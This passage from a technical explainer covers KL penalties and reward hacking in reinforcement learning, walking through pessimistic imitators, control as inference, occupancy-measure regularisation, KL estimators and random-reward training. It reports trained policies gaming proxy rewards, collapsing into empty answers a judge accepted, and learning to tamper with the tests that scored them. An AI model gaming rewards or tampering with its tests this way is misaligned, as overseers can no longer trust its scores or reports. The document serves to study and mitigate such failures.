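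Cohen and colleagues concede that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if the constraint fails even with such an imitator, better prediction alone is not a reason to trust it. They also note that language models, though not explicitly Bayesian, learn by minimising the divergence of the data from their predictions, which is the right objective from a Bayesian point of view. This makes it plausible that stronger language models will come closer to the idealised case, but it doesn't show that they will come close enough for the bound to matter.

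The bound also matters only if the budget is large enough. Ten nats correspond to about 14 bits of program, and nobody can describe a reward function, an event and a search procedure in 14 bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing for budgets of this size. The true divergence could be much smaller than the bound, especially if the earlier conversation has already described the goal, since the imitator can then use that description. Developers who keep the total at a few nats can still rule out most branches, but they also give up most of what reinforcement learning could achieve.

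The experiment was small, with one environment, one language model and seven runs. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. The team discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent received much less reward than the others. The reported results therefore show what happens when optimisation succeeds, but are weaker evidence of how often it does. The reward also made silence unusually attractive, because it gave half marks for an empty line and allowed an unlimited number of them. A designer who noticed this flaw could fix it quickly, but the penalty is meant to protect against flaws that nobody has noticed.

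Readers of the paper raised a different objection online. If an agent can work out what will earn reward in a new situation, an imitator should be able to work out what normal behaviour would be there, so the imitator is not obviously at a disadvantage. Another reader replied that goals often cover situations that habits don't. Winning at chess is well defined in positions that no demonstrator has reached, and people may want a machine to cure malaria by steps that no person would have taken. This is why the gap between reward and imitation could be wide, and why a constraint that closes it will block some useful behaviour.

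According to the paper's abstract, all leading language models have a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base policy, but some developers have since dropped that penalty. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, Lambert says that regularisation has returned in another form with large-scale tool use. It now limits drift from the policy that generated the training samples. That policy changes during training, so this restrains each update but doesn't cap the total distance from the starting model. The theorem assumes a fixed reference, so it doesn't apply directly to these systems, which lack even the imperfect protection of a penalty towards a fixed base policy.

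### Would another distance do better?

*Total variation distance*, a common alternative to KL divergence, is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a policy gives one response one percentage point more probability than the reference does, and another response one point less, the distance is 0.01, however rare the responses are.

Capping total variation instead is worse for safety. Cohen and colleagues prove that if this cap is the only constraint, the optimal policy makes an action more probable than it is under the reference only if that action maximises expected reward. If an inferior action had gained probability, moving a little of that gain to a reward-maximising action would raise the reward without increasing the distance, so the policy could not have been optimal. The optimal policy therefore adds only reward-maximising behaviour,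 even when that is what designers fear.

Even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy, a cap of 0.01 lets the policy put 1% of its probability on an action the reference would never take. The same change would make the KL divergence infinite. KL has this advantage only when the reference gives the bad action a probability of exactly zero. A demonstrator can do that, but a Bayesian imitator with a wide list of candidates almost never does, so the advantage disappears when an imitator replaces the demonstrator.

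### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL constraint but replacing the imitator with a *pessimistic* one, which they take from earlier work on imitation learning. It gives each action the lowest probability that any credible candidate gives it. Candidates are ranked from highest weight to lowest, and each is credible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the candidates above it.

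Suppose α is 0.2 and three candidate teachers have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the first two qualify, because a candidate needs a weight of at least 0.2. The first candidate stays silent 1% of the time, the second never does, and the third does half the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator takes the weighted average of all three and gives silence a probability of 5.6%, which an optimiser can amplify. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability among the first two, so it gives silence a probability of zero and speaking a probability of 99%.

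These probabilities add up to only 99%. With the remaining 1% probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do instead of choosing an action. It asks more often when the credible candidates disagree more, which happens most in unfamiliar situations, where an ordinary imitator is easiest to exploit.

The guarantee follows in two steps. If α is smaller than δ times the starting weight of the true model of the demonstrator, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ that model stays among the credible candidates forever. As long as it does, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Lower reference probabilities make every log ratio larger, so

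KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ demonstrator).

Any policy within the allowed KL divergence from the imitator is therefore also within the same divergence from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, neither will the policy. Cohen and colleagues describe this as changing the rule from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The guarantee closes only the gap between the imitator and the human demonstrator. Under a KL budget, a policy may still steer choices that the demonstrator makes at random, and may still take the demonstrator's rare actions more often than the demonstrator does.

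The imitator needs help less often over time. The sum of its cubed probability of asking over all time is finite, so that probability can exceed 10%, or any other fixed level, only finitely many times. That number could be very large. Nobody knows the starting weight of the true model, so α has to be small to be safe, and a small α admits more candidates, which leads to more disagreement and so more questions. If the true model takes 1,000 bits to describe, α must be below 2^(−1000).

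Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. Training several networks and taking the lowest of their probabilities might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data can share the same errors, as Bakshi and Bose's reward-model ensembles did because they had learned from the same labels. The proposal also limits how far a system can surpass its demonstrators, and it requires someone to be available to answer the system's questions.

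### Making novelty frightening to the agent

A later proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), needs no KL constraint. Its Bayesian agent maximises expected reward but is designed to distrust new situations. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible, for some large L. After long experience of rewards between 0 and 1, it therefore believes that trying anything new could bring a large loss and at most a small gain.

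The mechanism resembles the proof of Theorem 1. The agent's candidate models of the world include short programs that predict everything will go on as before until some event E, after which the reward will be −L. No experience before E can count against them. If L is one million, a 1-in-500,000 chance that the reward will be −L from now on is enough to lower the agent's expected reward to −1. At that point the design hands control to a trusted mentor. The same kind of model that weakens the KL constraint in the proof therefore makes this agent cautious.

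Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising policy never causes a sufficiently simple event unless a mentor has already caused it. They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps, although it calls on mentors less and less often. Protection against more complex events requires a larger L, and the main terms in the performance guarantee worsen roughly with the square of L. The agent is only as safe as its mentors, and it too cannot run on any real computer because it relies on Solomonoff induction.

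### Checking summaries as well as tokens

A simpler idea from the online discussion of the silent-teacher experiment is that a KL penalty could compare texts at several scales, from single tokens up to a short summary of the whole conversation. A transcript in which every token is likely may have a very odd summary, such as "the teacher never says anything". Designers of image classifiers have similarly tried examining each image at several scales to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes that fool the classifier.

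Comparing summaries of the trained policy's texts with summaries of the imitator's own texts adds no new constraint. By the data-processing inequality, summarising cannot increase the divergence, so any policy within the KL limit on whole texts is also within it on summaries. The reader who suggested the comparison noted that a penalty towards the true demonstrator would cover summaries automatically, but that such a penalty isn't available.

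Summaries of real conversations would be more useful, because there are far fewer possible summaries than full texts and people can count how often each one occurs. If a silent teacher appears in most of the policy's transcripts and in none of 1,000 human ones, people can see that something has changed without estimating token probabilities. The check works only if the summary includes the feature that has gone wrong, and a policy trained against it could learn to write transcripts whose summaries look ordinary. Nobody in the discussion had tried this check.

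## Chance in the environment

The student in the silent-teacher experiment was part of the agent's environment, and it replied to silence in nearly the same way every time. Most environments are less predictable, and a policy cannot control their chance events, however large its KL divergence.

Suppose a language model plays a board game in text and writes the result of each die roll itself, choosing each of the six numbers with equal probability. Reinforcement learning can make it write six every time, which adds log 6, or about 1.8 nats, to the KL divergence per roll. If the model instead calls an outside program that rolls the die, each call returns a six with probability 1/6, whatever the policy does.

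The policy can still choose what to do after a roll. Suppose only the last roll counts, and after each roll the reference policy is equally likely to stop or roll again. Another policy could keep rolling until it gets a six, then stop. Each decision adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence, and getting a six takes six rolls on average, so ending every turn with a six adds about 4.2 nats. The die is still fair, because the policy has changed only its own random choice of when to stop.

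### Control as inference

In its simplest form, *control as inference*, a mathematical approach to reinforcement learning, blurs this distinction. It treats choosing actions as a problem of reasoning from evidence. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains the approach by adding to each step of a run an imaginary observation of whether that step was "optimal". A step with reward r is optimal with probability exp(r). (Rewards must be zero or less, but subtracting a constant from every reward ensures this without changing the result.) One then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions were probably taken.

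By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each whole run is proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward. This is exponential tilting with β = 1, applied to everything that happens in the run. Levine starts from a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability, but notes that any other starting policy can be incorporated into the reward.

If each action has only one possible result, the tilt changes only the policy. This is the case for a language model that writes text without outside tools, so the tilting formula works there. If results are partly random, the tilt also makes lucky results more probable. This amounts to assuming that the agent can change the environment's probabilities, with a penalty for moving them away from their true values.

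The error appears in how the method values an action. Write s for the current situation, a for the action, s′ for the situation that follows, and V(s′) for the value of being there. The value of the action comes out as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log E[ exp(V(s′)/β) ],

where the average runs over the possible next situations. An ordinary calculation would use the plain average of V(s′). The exponential gives most of the weight to the best possible result, even if that result is unlikely.

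Suppose β = 1 and the agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 10 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. The gamble's mean is 0.1, but the formula values it at

log( 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 ) = 5.4.

In effect, the calculation treats the gamble as if it succeeded 99.6% of the time, for an average reward of 9.96, and then subtracts 4.56 for the KL divergence between those odds and the true ones. The agent can't achieve this result because it can't change the odds of the gamble.

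Rare disasters barely affect the formula's result. An option with a reward of 2 in 99 cases out of 100 and −1,000 in the other has a mean reward of about −8, but the formula values it at 1.99. Levine warns that policies computed this way can lead to disastrous outcomes.

The size of the error depends on β. The formula gives the first gamble a value of 0.17 at β = 10, close to its mean, and 9.5 at β = 0.1, close to the full prize. If the results are normally distributed, the formula adds the variance divided by 2β to the mean. Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic reward subtracts exactly this amount, because it is the same formula with the signs reversed.

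### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair is to forbid the calculation from changing the environment. The *dynamics*, meaning the probability of each next situation given the current situation and action, stay at their true values, and only the policy can move. Maximising reward minus the KL penalty under this restriction gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ],

V(s) = β log Σ ρ(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ).

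The exponential now applies only to the agent's choice among actions, and the environment's random outcomes are averaged by their probabilities. As in the one-step case, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(Q/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

If the reference policy chooses evenly between the sure reward and the first gamble, the two methods give very different policies at β = 1:

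| Method | Probability of gambling | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.55 |
| Tilting whole runs | 98.8% | 0.11 |
| Dynamics held fixed | 29% | 0.74 |

The faulty policy earns less average reward than the untrained policy, even before subtracting its KL penalty. The repaired policy still gambles 29% of the time because at β = 1 a difference of 0.9 in average reward changes the odds by a factor of only 2.5.

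The earlier formula, β log Z, gives the best attainable value of the penalised objective when the policy picks the complete response by itself, but only an upper limit when the environment involves chance. In the gambling example, β log Z is 4.7, while the best any real policy can achieve is 0.65.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty mostly avoids the error. The algorithm samples runs from the real environment, where good and bad luck occur at their true rates, and averages the rewards. Levine shows that this kind of training optimises the repaired objective. The error becomes a risk again if a designer gives more weight to whole runs that turned out well, because some of them did so by luck.

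### Imitating successful runs

Developers often do something close to this. They collect runs, keep the successful ones, and train the policy to imitate the actions in them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this *success conditioning*. Language model developers commonly fine-tune on answers that a checker accepted, and some developers filter robot training runs in the same way.

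Successful runs contain more good luck than ordinary runs, so one might expect the imitator to become reckless. Russo proves that it doesn't, provided that success is what the designers actually want and the imitation is exact. The new policy copies the actions but cannot recreate the luck. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability of each action by

(chance of success after this action) / (average chance of success).

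An action's chance of success already averages over everything the environment might do, so the action gains probability only if it succeeds more often than average.

For a single decision, weighting actions by their success rates raises the overall success rate by a fraction equal to the variance of those rates divided by the square of their mean. Russo calls this fraction, which cannot be negative, the *action-influence*. In longer tasks, it gives a lower limit on the relative improvement from each situation, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

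The action-influence also equals the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies. Russo shows that success conditioning is the exact solution to an optimisation problem with a chi-squared limit, which is determined by the data. A chi-squared limit restricts increases in the probability of rare actions much more than a KL limit does. With a KL limit of 0.1 nats, a policy can raise an action's probability from one in a million to 1.2%, as in the earlier example, but with a chi-squared limit of 0.1 it can raise it to only 0.03%.

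Because of this caution, the policy may hardly improve. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the old policy chooses each equally often. Imitating the successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain.

The imitator's behavior depends on how the designer defines success. In the gambling example, a faithful definition would mark a result as a success with probability equal to its reward divided by 10. The sure reward then succeeds 10% of the time and the gamble 1%, so the imitator takes the sure reward in 91% of cases and earns 0.92 on average. If success instead means a reward above 5, only the gamble can succeed, so the imitator always gambles and its average reward falls to 0.1.

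Thresholds like this are common when rewards are not simply pass or fail. Russo tests them on 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1. One option reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold works better than the faithful definition, because the reliable option passes it far more often than the volatile ones do. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option passes 92% of the time, and a typical volatile option passes about 30% of the time. At 0.99, the figures are 1.5% and 6%, so imitating the successes favours the volatile options and lowers the average reward.

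The theorem covers exact imitation, which real training only approximates. Russo's bound on the loss from imperfect imitation grows with the mismatch between the situations in successful runs and those the new policy will meet. A language model that only writes text has no such mismatch. But in a random environment, successful runs may contain few examples of how to recover from bad luck.

### An agent that exploited its simulator

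Designers sometimes replace the real environment with a learned simulator, and an agent may be able to influence what looks like chance there. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what happens next in a scene from the video game Doom where the player must dodge fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

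The network predicted a range of possible next frames and drew one at random. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the draw was. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player making random moves would survive. At this setting, the simulated monsters hardly ever fired. Ha and Schmidhuber also saw an agent move in ways that kept fireballs from forming or made partly formed ones vanish, which no movement can do in the real game.

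Raising the temperature made the flaws harder to exploit. At 1.15, the agent survived for 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game, its best result there. At 1.3, the simulated game became so hard that both scores fell, to 732 and 753 steps.

The experiment used no KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much one would have helped. It is part of the history of this subject because the agent gained control over events that its designers had meant to be random. The tilted calculation in control as inference only assumes this kind of control, but an agent in a learned simulator can actually have it, and loses it when moved to the real environment.

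### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Even when the dynamics are correct, a slight change in behaviour can greatly change where an agent ends up. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a self-driving car on a coastal road beside a cliff. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road. The proxy reward favours arriving quickly and ignores whether the car stays on the road. A slightly higher chance of a sharp turn towards the cliff can lead to disaster.

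In an invented example, the reference policy makes the fatal turn with a probability of one in a million each second, so the car crashes in 0.36% of one-hour trips. If a trained policy raises that probability to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats per second of driving, but the car crashes in 97% of trips.

The car drives for about 16 minutes on average before it crashes or the hour ends, so the total divergence is 5.7 nats, which is less reassuring than the figure per second. Laidlaw and colleagues average action divergence over time, which can hide a large total, just as averaging over tokens can. Capping the total would limit how much more likely a crash could become, but harmless changes would also count toward the cap. For example, if two controls do the same thing and the reference policy picks between them with equal probability, always using the left one adds 0.69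 nats each time without affecting the trip.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the policies' *occupancy measures* instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action, usually with later steps counting for less. A simpler version records only the situations. In the car example, with all seconds counting equally, the reference policy spends about 0.2% of its time in the wreck and the trained policy spends 73%.

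In a 2025 revision, they prove that no penalty on the average action divergence can guarantee safety in every environment, whether it uses KL, chi-squared or any other measure in the same family. In their counterexample, the reference policy has a small probability of leaving a good situation at each step, say one in a thousand, and another policy doubles that probability. This adds only about 0.0004 nats of KL divergence per step, but in a long enough task it reduces the time spent in the good situation by about a third. If the proxy reward favours leaving, the penalised objective improves while true utility falls.

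### A guarantee based on occupancy

A chi-squared penalty on occupancy does give a guarantee. Let c be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in units of its own standard deviation there. If c is positive, then

true gain ≥ (1/c) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²) ),

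where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the trained policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's.

The proof splits the proxy reward into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. On the reference policy's data, the remainder has variance 1 − c². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the remainder can grow when the policy visits some situations more often, as in Bakshi and Bose's bound for robot plans.

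If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9 standard deviations, true utility must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations when the chi-squared divergence is 1, but could fall by as much as 0.375 when the divergence is 4. The car's divergence would be about 300, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

Designers can estimate the correlation between the proxy and true rewards for some learned rewards. If a reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9. Designers can then train the policy to maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The penalty can be smaller when the correlation is higher.

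### The experiments

No formula gives the occupancy measure in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They use its output to estimate how much more often the trained policy visits each situation, and they subtract a corresponding penalty from the reward.

They tested this on four simulated tasks in which unrestricted training goes badly wrong:

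- In a traffic simulation, the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars and the true reward is a short commute. The trained cars block a highway on-ramp so that traffic on the highway can move faster.
- In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy reward leaves out their political cost.
- In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin, and the proxy reward puts its price ahead of the patient's health.
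- In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes, but it gets proxy reward for standing at a sprinkler where all the tomatoes look watered.

In the diabetes task, small changes accumulate. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little from the reference policy at any one step, but the patient's blood sugar eventually moves far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

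| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

A well-chosen KL penalty on actions prevented the disasters in every task, and in the traffic task it allowed most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, however, a penalty strong enough to stop the harmful changes also stopped the useful ones, leaving the policy about as good as the reference. The occupancy penalty allowed real improvement on all four tasks, although in the pandemic task the policy still did far worse than one trained on the true reward.

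Most of this benefit seems to come from measuring occupancy rather than from using chi-squared. A KL penalty on occupancy did nearly as well as chi-squared in the insulin task, at −48.9, and fairly well in traffic, at −1.25. Chi-squared made a large difference only on the tomato task, where it scored 9.17 against 6.86 for KL.

### Limits of the occupancy penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which a designer would not have. The choice of coefficient strongly affects the results. In the traffic task, half the best coefficient barely changed the median, but the results varied enormously from run to run. With a quarter of it, the median fell to −54, almost as bad as with no penalty.

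The guarantee can also fail in real training. According to the theorem, the strongest chi-squared penalty tested in the insulin task should have been more than enough to keep the policy from doing worse than the reference, but the median result was −113, well below the reference policy's −73. The theorem assumes an exact penalty and an optimal policy. The experiment used a network's estimate of the penalty and an imperfect training algorithm, and one or both must have caused the poor result.

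Even with an exact penalty, safety is easier to guarantee than improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where a better policy exists but the guarantee can never be used to confirm an improvement. The chi-squared divergence is also infinite for any policy that visits a situation the reference policy never reaches, so the method rules out such policies even when they are better. The guarantee concerns averages, so it permits a rare disaster if enough small gains outweigh it.

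For a chatbot that writes a single response, penalising occupancy is the same as penalising actions. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared only the chi-squared and KL divergences. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against a small reward model and scored it with a much larger one. Chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, up from 16.37 before training. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4o mini, the typical chi-squared model beat the starting model 52.8% of the time and the typical KL model 51.5%. The difference in reliability was clearer, since one of the five KL runs collapsed to a win rate of 12%.

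Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. Whether they do depends on how a situation is defined. If a situation is the full transcript so far, including every tool's reply, the environment's probabilities cancel and the KL divergence between occupancy measures again equals the total over the model's own tokens, with the same discount for later steps. The two penalties can differ only if different transcripts can lead to the same situation, such as "the customer's files are gone". Someone has to choose which features of the world define a situation, and if the files are not included, losing them does not affect the occupancy penalty.

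## What training by sampling finds

The theorems show that high-scoring policies exist close to the reference policy, but training still has to find them. A branch that never appears in the responses sampled during training earns no reward, so training does not directly make it more likely.

If a branch has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 samples have about a 10% chance of including it. A run with 128 prompts per step, 16 responses per prompt and 300 steps draws about 614,000 responses, which raises the chance to 46%. But sampling the branch once may have little effect, because a single update changes the probabilities only slightly and the branch may not appear again for a long time.

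As a branch gets rarer, the number of samples needed to find it grows much faster than the KL divergence needed to make it certain. Making a one-in-a-trillion branch certain adds only twice as many nats as making a one-in-a-million branch certain, but seeing it once takes, on average, a million times as many samples. Training may therefore never find rewards as rare as those that cause catastrophic Goodhart.

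*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a limit of this kind for algorithms that can use a language model only by sampling from it. The running time of any such algorithm depends on the model's *coverage*, roughly the probability it already gives to good responses. The theorem applies to a simplified class of models. It concerns good responses, but an algorithm that receives only rewards should have the same difficulty finding bad responses that score well.

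*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain trigger. The harm depended on the product of how often the untrained policy produced the trigger and how much the trigger raised the reward. Accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with one trigger, and 0.6% with another. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

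Chance discovery may also explain why runs with the same settings end differently. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged mathematics answers. Five of the 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another experiment, the policy could tamper with the tests that scored it, and it learned to do so in 2 of 8 runs.

### Easier routes to an unlikely branch

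A branch's low original probability is less of an obstacle if partial progress toward it earns reward. Take the twenty fair binary choices that together have a one-in-a-million chance of all going a particular way. If only the full combination earns a reward, it takes about a million samples to produce it once. If each correct choice earns a twentieth of the reward, an ordinary response gets about ten right and responses with twelve or thirteen score above average, so training can start improving every choice from the first batch. The final policy is equally far from the reference in both cases.

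A branch can also become more likely in stages. Suppose its opening appears once in 1,000 responses, and the second step follows that opening once in 1,000 times. The whole branch then appears about once in a million responses. If the opening alone earns slightly more reward than usual, training makes the opening common, and the whole branch appears about once in 1,000 responses.

Training can also reach a behaviour through a milder version of it, as happened when Kwa and colleagues rewarded a model for writing "the". The original model would almost never have produced the final text, but each stage of training was close to the one before.

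Designers often add partial rewards to help a policy learn a difficult task. The same rewards can help it find an exploit if they also increase as the policy gets closer to the exploit.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

The training program cannot add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from the tokens it has sampled. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log ratio log(π/ρ) for each sampled token. A popular alternative, K3, is

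ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π).

Both have the right average. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

But training also needs the right *gradient*, the direction in which to change the network. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains how an estimator with the right average can give the wrong gradient. A change in the policy alters both the estimate for each sampled token and which tokens the policy samples. If the program subtracts the estimate from the reward, the gradient includes only the change in sampling, whereas if it puts the estimate directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises, the gradient includes only the change in the estimates. For K1, the change in the estimates contributes zero to the gradient on average, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the right gradient. Using K1 in the loss, or K3 in either place, gives the wrong gradient.

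This can go badly wrong. In the example of Anna and Maria, the reference policy uses the two names equally often. Suppose the trained policy chooses Anna in 90% of stories.

| Name | Share of stories | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Maria | 10% | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| Average | | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Subtracting K1 from the reward lowers the reward for Anna and raises it for Maria, which moves the policy back towards an even split. Subtracting K3 lowers the reward for Maria much more than for Anna, so the penalty moves the policy further from the reference.

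Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, puts K3 in the loss. For each token, this gives the gradient of the *forward* KL divergence, KL(ρ ‖ π), which averages over the reference's choices instead of the trained policy's. Making a fair coin always land heads gives a divergence of 0.69 nats in the usual direction, KL(π ‖ ρ), and an infinite divergence in the forward direction. Raising the probability of a single choice from one in a million to 1.2% gives 0.10 nats in the usual direction and only 0.012 in the forward one. GRPO's version therefore strongly penalises eliminating an option but penalises rare departures from the reference even less than the usual direction does, and the exponential tilting formula does not describe its optimum exactly.

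*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) covers a third estimator, K2, which is half the squared log ratio. Its average doesn't equal the KL divergence, but putting it in the loss gives the right gradient for each token's KL divergence.

The Mila team tested these choices by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1:

- K3 in the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every β.
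- K1 in the loss has no effect on average but adds noise. Some runs matched training without a penalty, and others became unstable.
- K3 in the loss was stable.
- K1 in the reward was stable and gave the most accurate models.

At β = 0.05, Qwen trained with K1 in the reward scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms, than Qwen trained with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Accuracy fell as β rose. The experiments measured correct answers, so they show that a wrongly implemented penalty can ruin training, but not how well a correct one prevents reward hacking.

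### Setting the strength of the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues reached their target divergences with a simple feedback rule, which the RLHF Book lecture sets out. The program computes the relative error, (KL − target)/target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by

1 + 0.1 × error.

If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, the error is 0.5. The limit reduces this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles after 35 updates. The rule brings runs with different random seeds to about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

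This rule controls how far the policy moves but not how its behavior changes. If an exploit pushes the divergence above 10 nats, β rises until the divergence comes back down, but the policy can still use all 10 nats for the exploit. With a fixed β, a larger reward can outweigh the penalty for a larger divergence.

Most current recipes use a small fixed β or no penalty at all. The lecture's reasons for this are faster learning, more reliable rewards, and a problem that arises in long tasks with tools. Training often uses responses from a slightly older copy of the policy, and the software that generates text may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the network. These mismatches build up over many turns. In Lambert's work on terminal agents, instabilities were absent below five turns and increased past ten. Several new methods therefore ignore tokens whose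 probabilities differ too much between the two copies.

A penalty for moving away from the original model can still help here. In the Mila team's experiments with responses from much older copies of the model, training was unstable without a penalty. Adding one with β = 0.005 stabilized it, provided the team used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

### Critical tokens

The KL penalty can also stop training from keeping a useful discovery. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this with a GPT-2 model of 85 million parameters. They first taught it to add numbers of up to N digits by writing out each step. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on slightly longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

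Most failures came from a few decisions. When the model copied a number one digit longer than those it had practised on, it might close the list too early and leave out a digit, and it never recovered from the mistake. Vassoyan and colleagues use the term *critical token* for such a position, which determines whether the answer will be right and where the original model is much less certain than elsewhere.

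They measured certainty on a scale from 0, when all tokens are equally likely, to 1, when one token is certain. They then multiplied the KL penalty at each token by

certaintyᵏ,

with k = 150 in the main experiment. At a certainty of 0.999, the token keeps 86% of its penalty. At 0.87, the penalty shrinks to less than a billionth. The policy can then change its mind freely where the reference is unsure, while the penalty still protects the routine steps.

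Before reinforcement learning, the model in the main test had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, and it got 69% of eight-digit problems right. It learned clearly better with the modified penalty than with the usual one. Its probability of choosing correctly at two critical tokens rose and stayed high with the modified penalty, but often fell back to its starting level with the usual one. In a test of other values of k, averaged over nine random seeds, values from 10 to 500 gave slightly better results than the usual penalty, though with wide error margins. Performance dropped sharply at k = 10,000.

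This result comes from one small model on one artificial task. The penalty coefficient was 5, very large for a task with a maximum reward of 1, and Vassoyan and colleagues report no comparison with a weaker ordinary penalty. Their method also cannot help where the reference model assigns high probability to a wrong choice.

This freedom was safe because an exact checker rewarded only correct sums. With a faulty reward, the same change would remove most of the penalty on the choices that a policy can already steer with the least KL divergence.

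### Learning from random rewards

Rewards that carry no information show how much of a policy's change comes from the training process itself. If a program rewards answers by coin flip, regardless of their content, every response has the same expected reward, so the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy. Yet in 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen-Math models on random rewards greatly improved their scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

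Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to *clipping*, a rule that limits how much an update can raise or lower a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%. Clipping might therefore favour answers that the model already found likely. Other researchers suspected that the models had seen the test problems before, or that the gains came from the way the tests were run.

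Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested the clipping explanation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least about 17 times as large as the clipping correction. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. These results are good evidence that clipping isn't the source of the gains.

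The model's answers became steadily more predictable with clipping and more varied without it. Scores could improve in either case, so lower variety does not explain the gains. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model improved its accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply.

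Whether a model improved seemed to depend on its initial ability. Average accuracy over six runs rose from 64% to 70% for the 7B Qwen model and from 66% to 74% for the Llama model, which was trained with clipping. A 1.5B Qwen model went from 48% to 49%. When Chen and colleagues switched the 7B model to harder training problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

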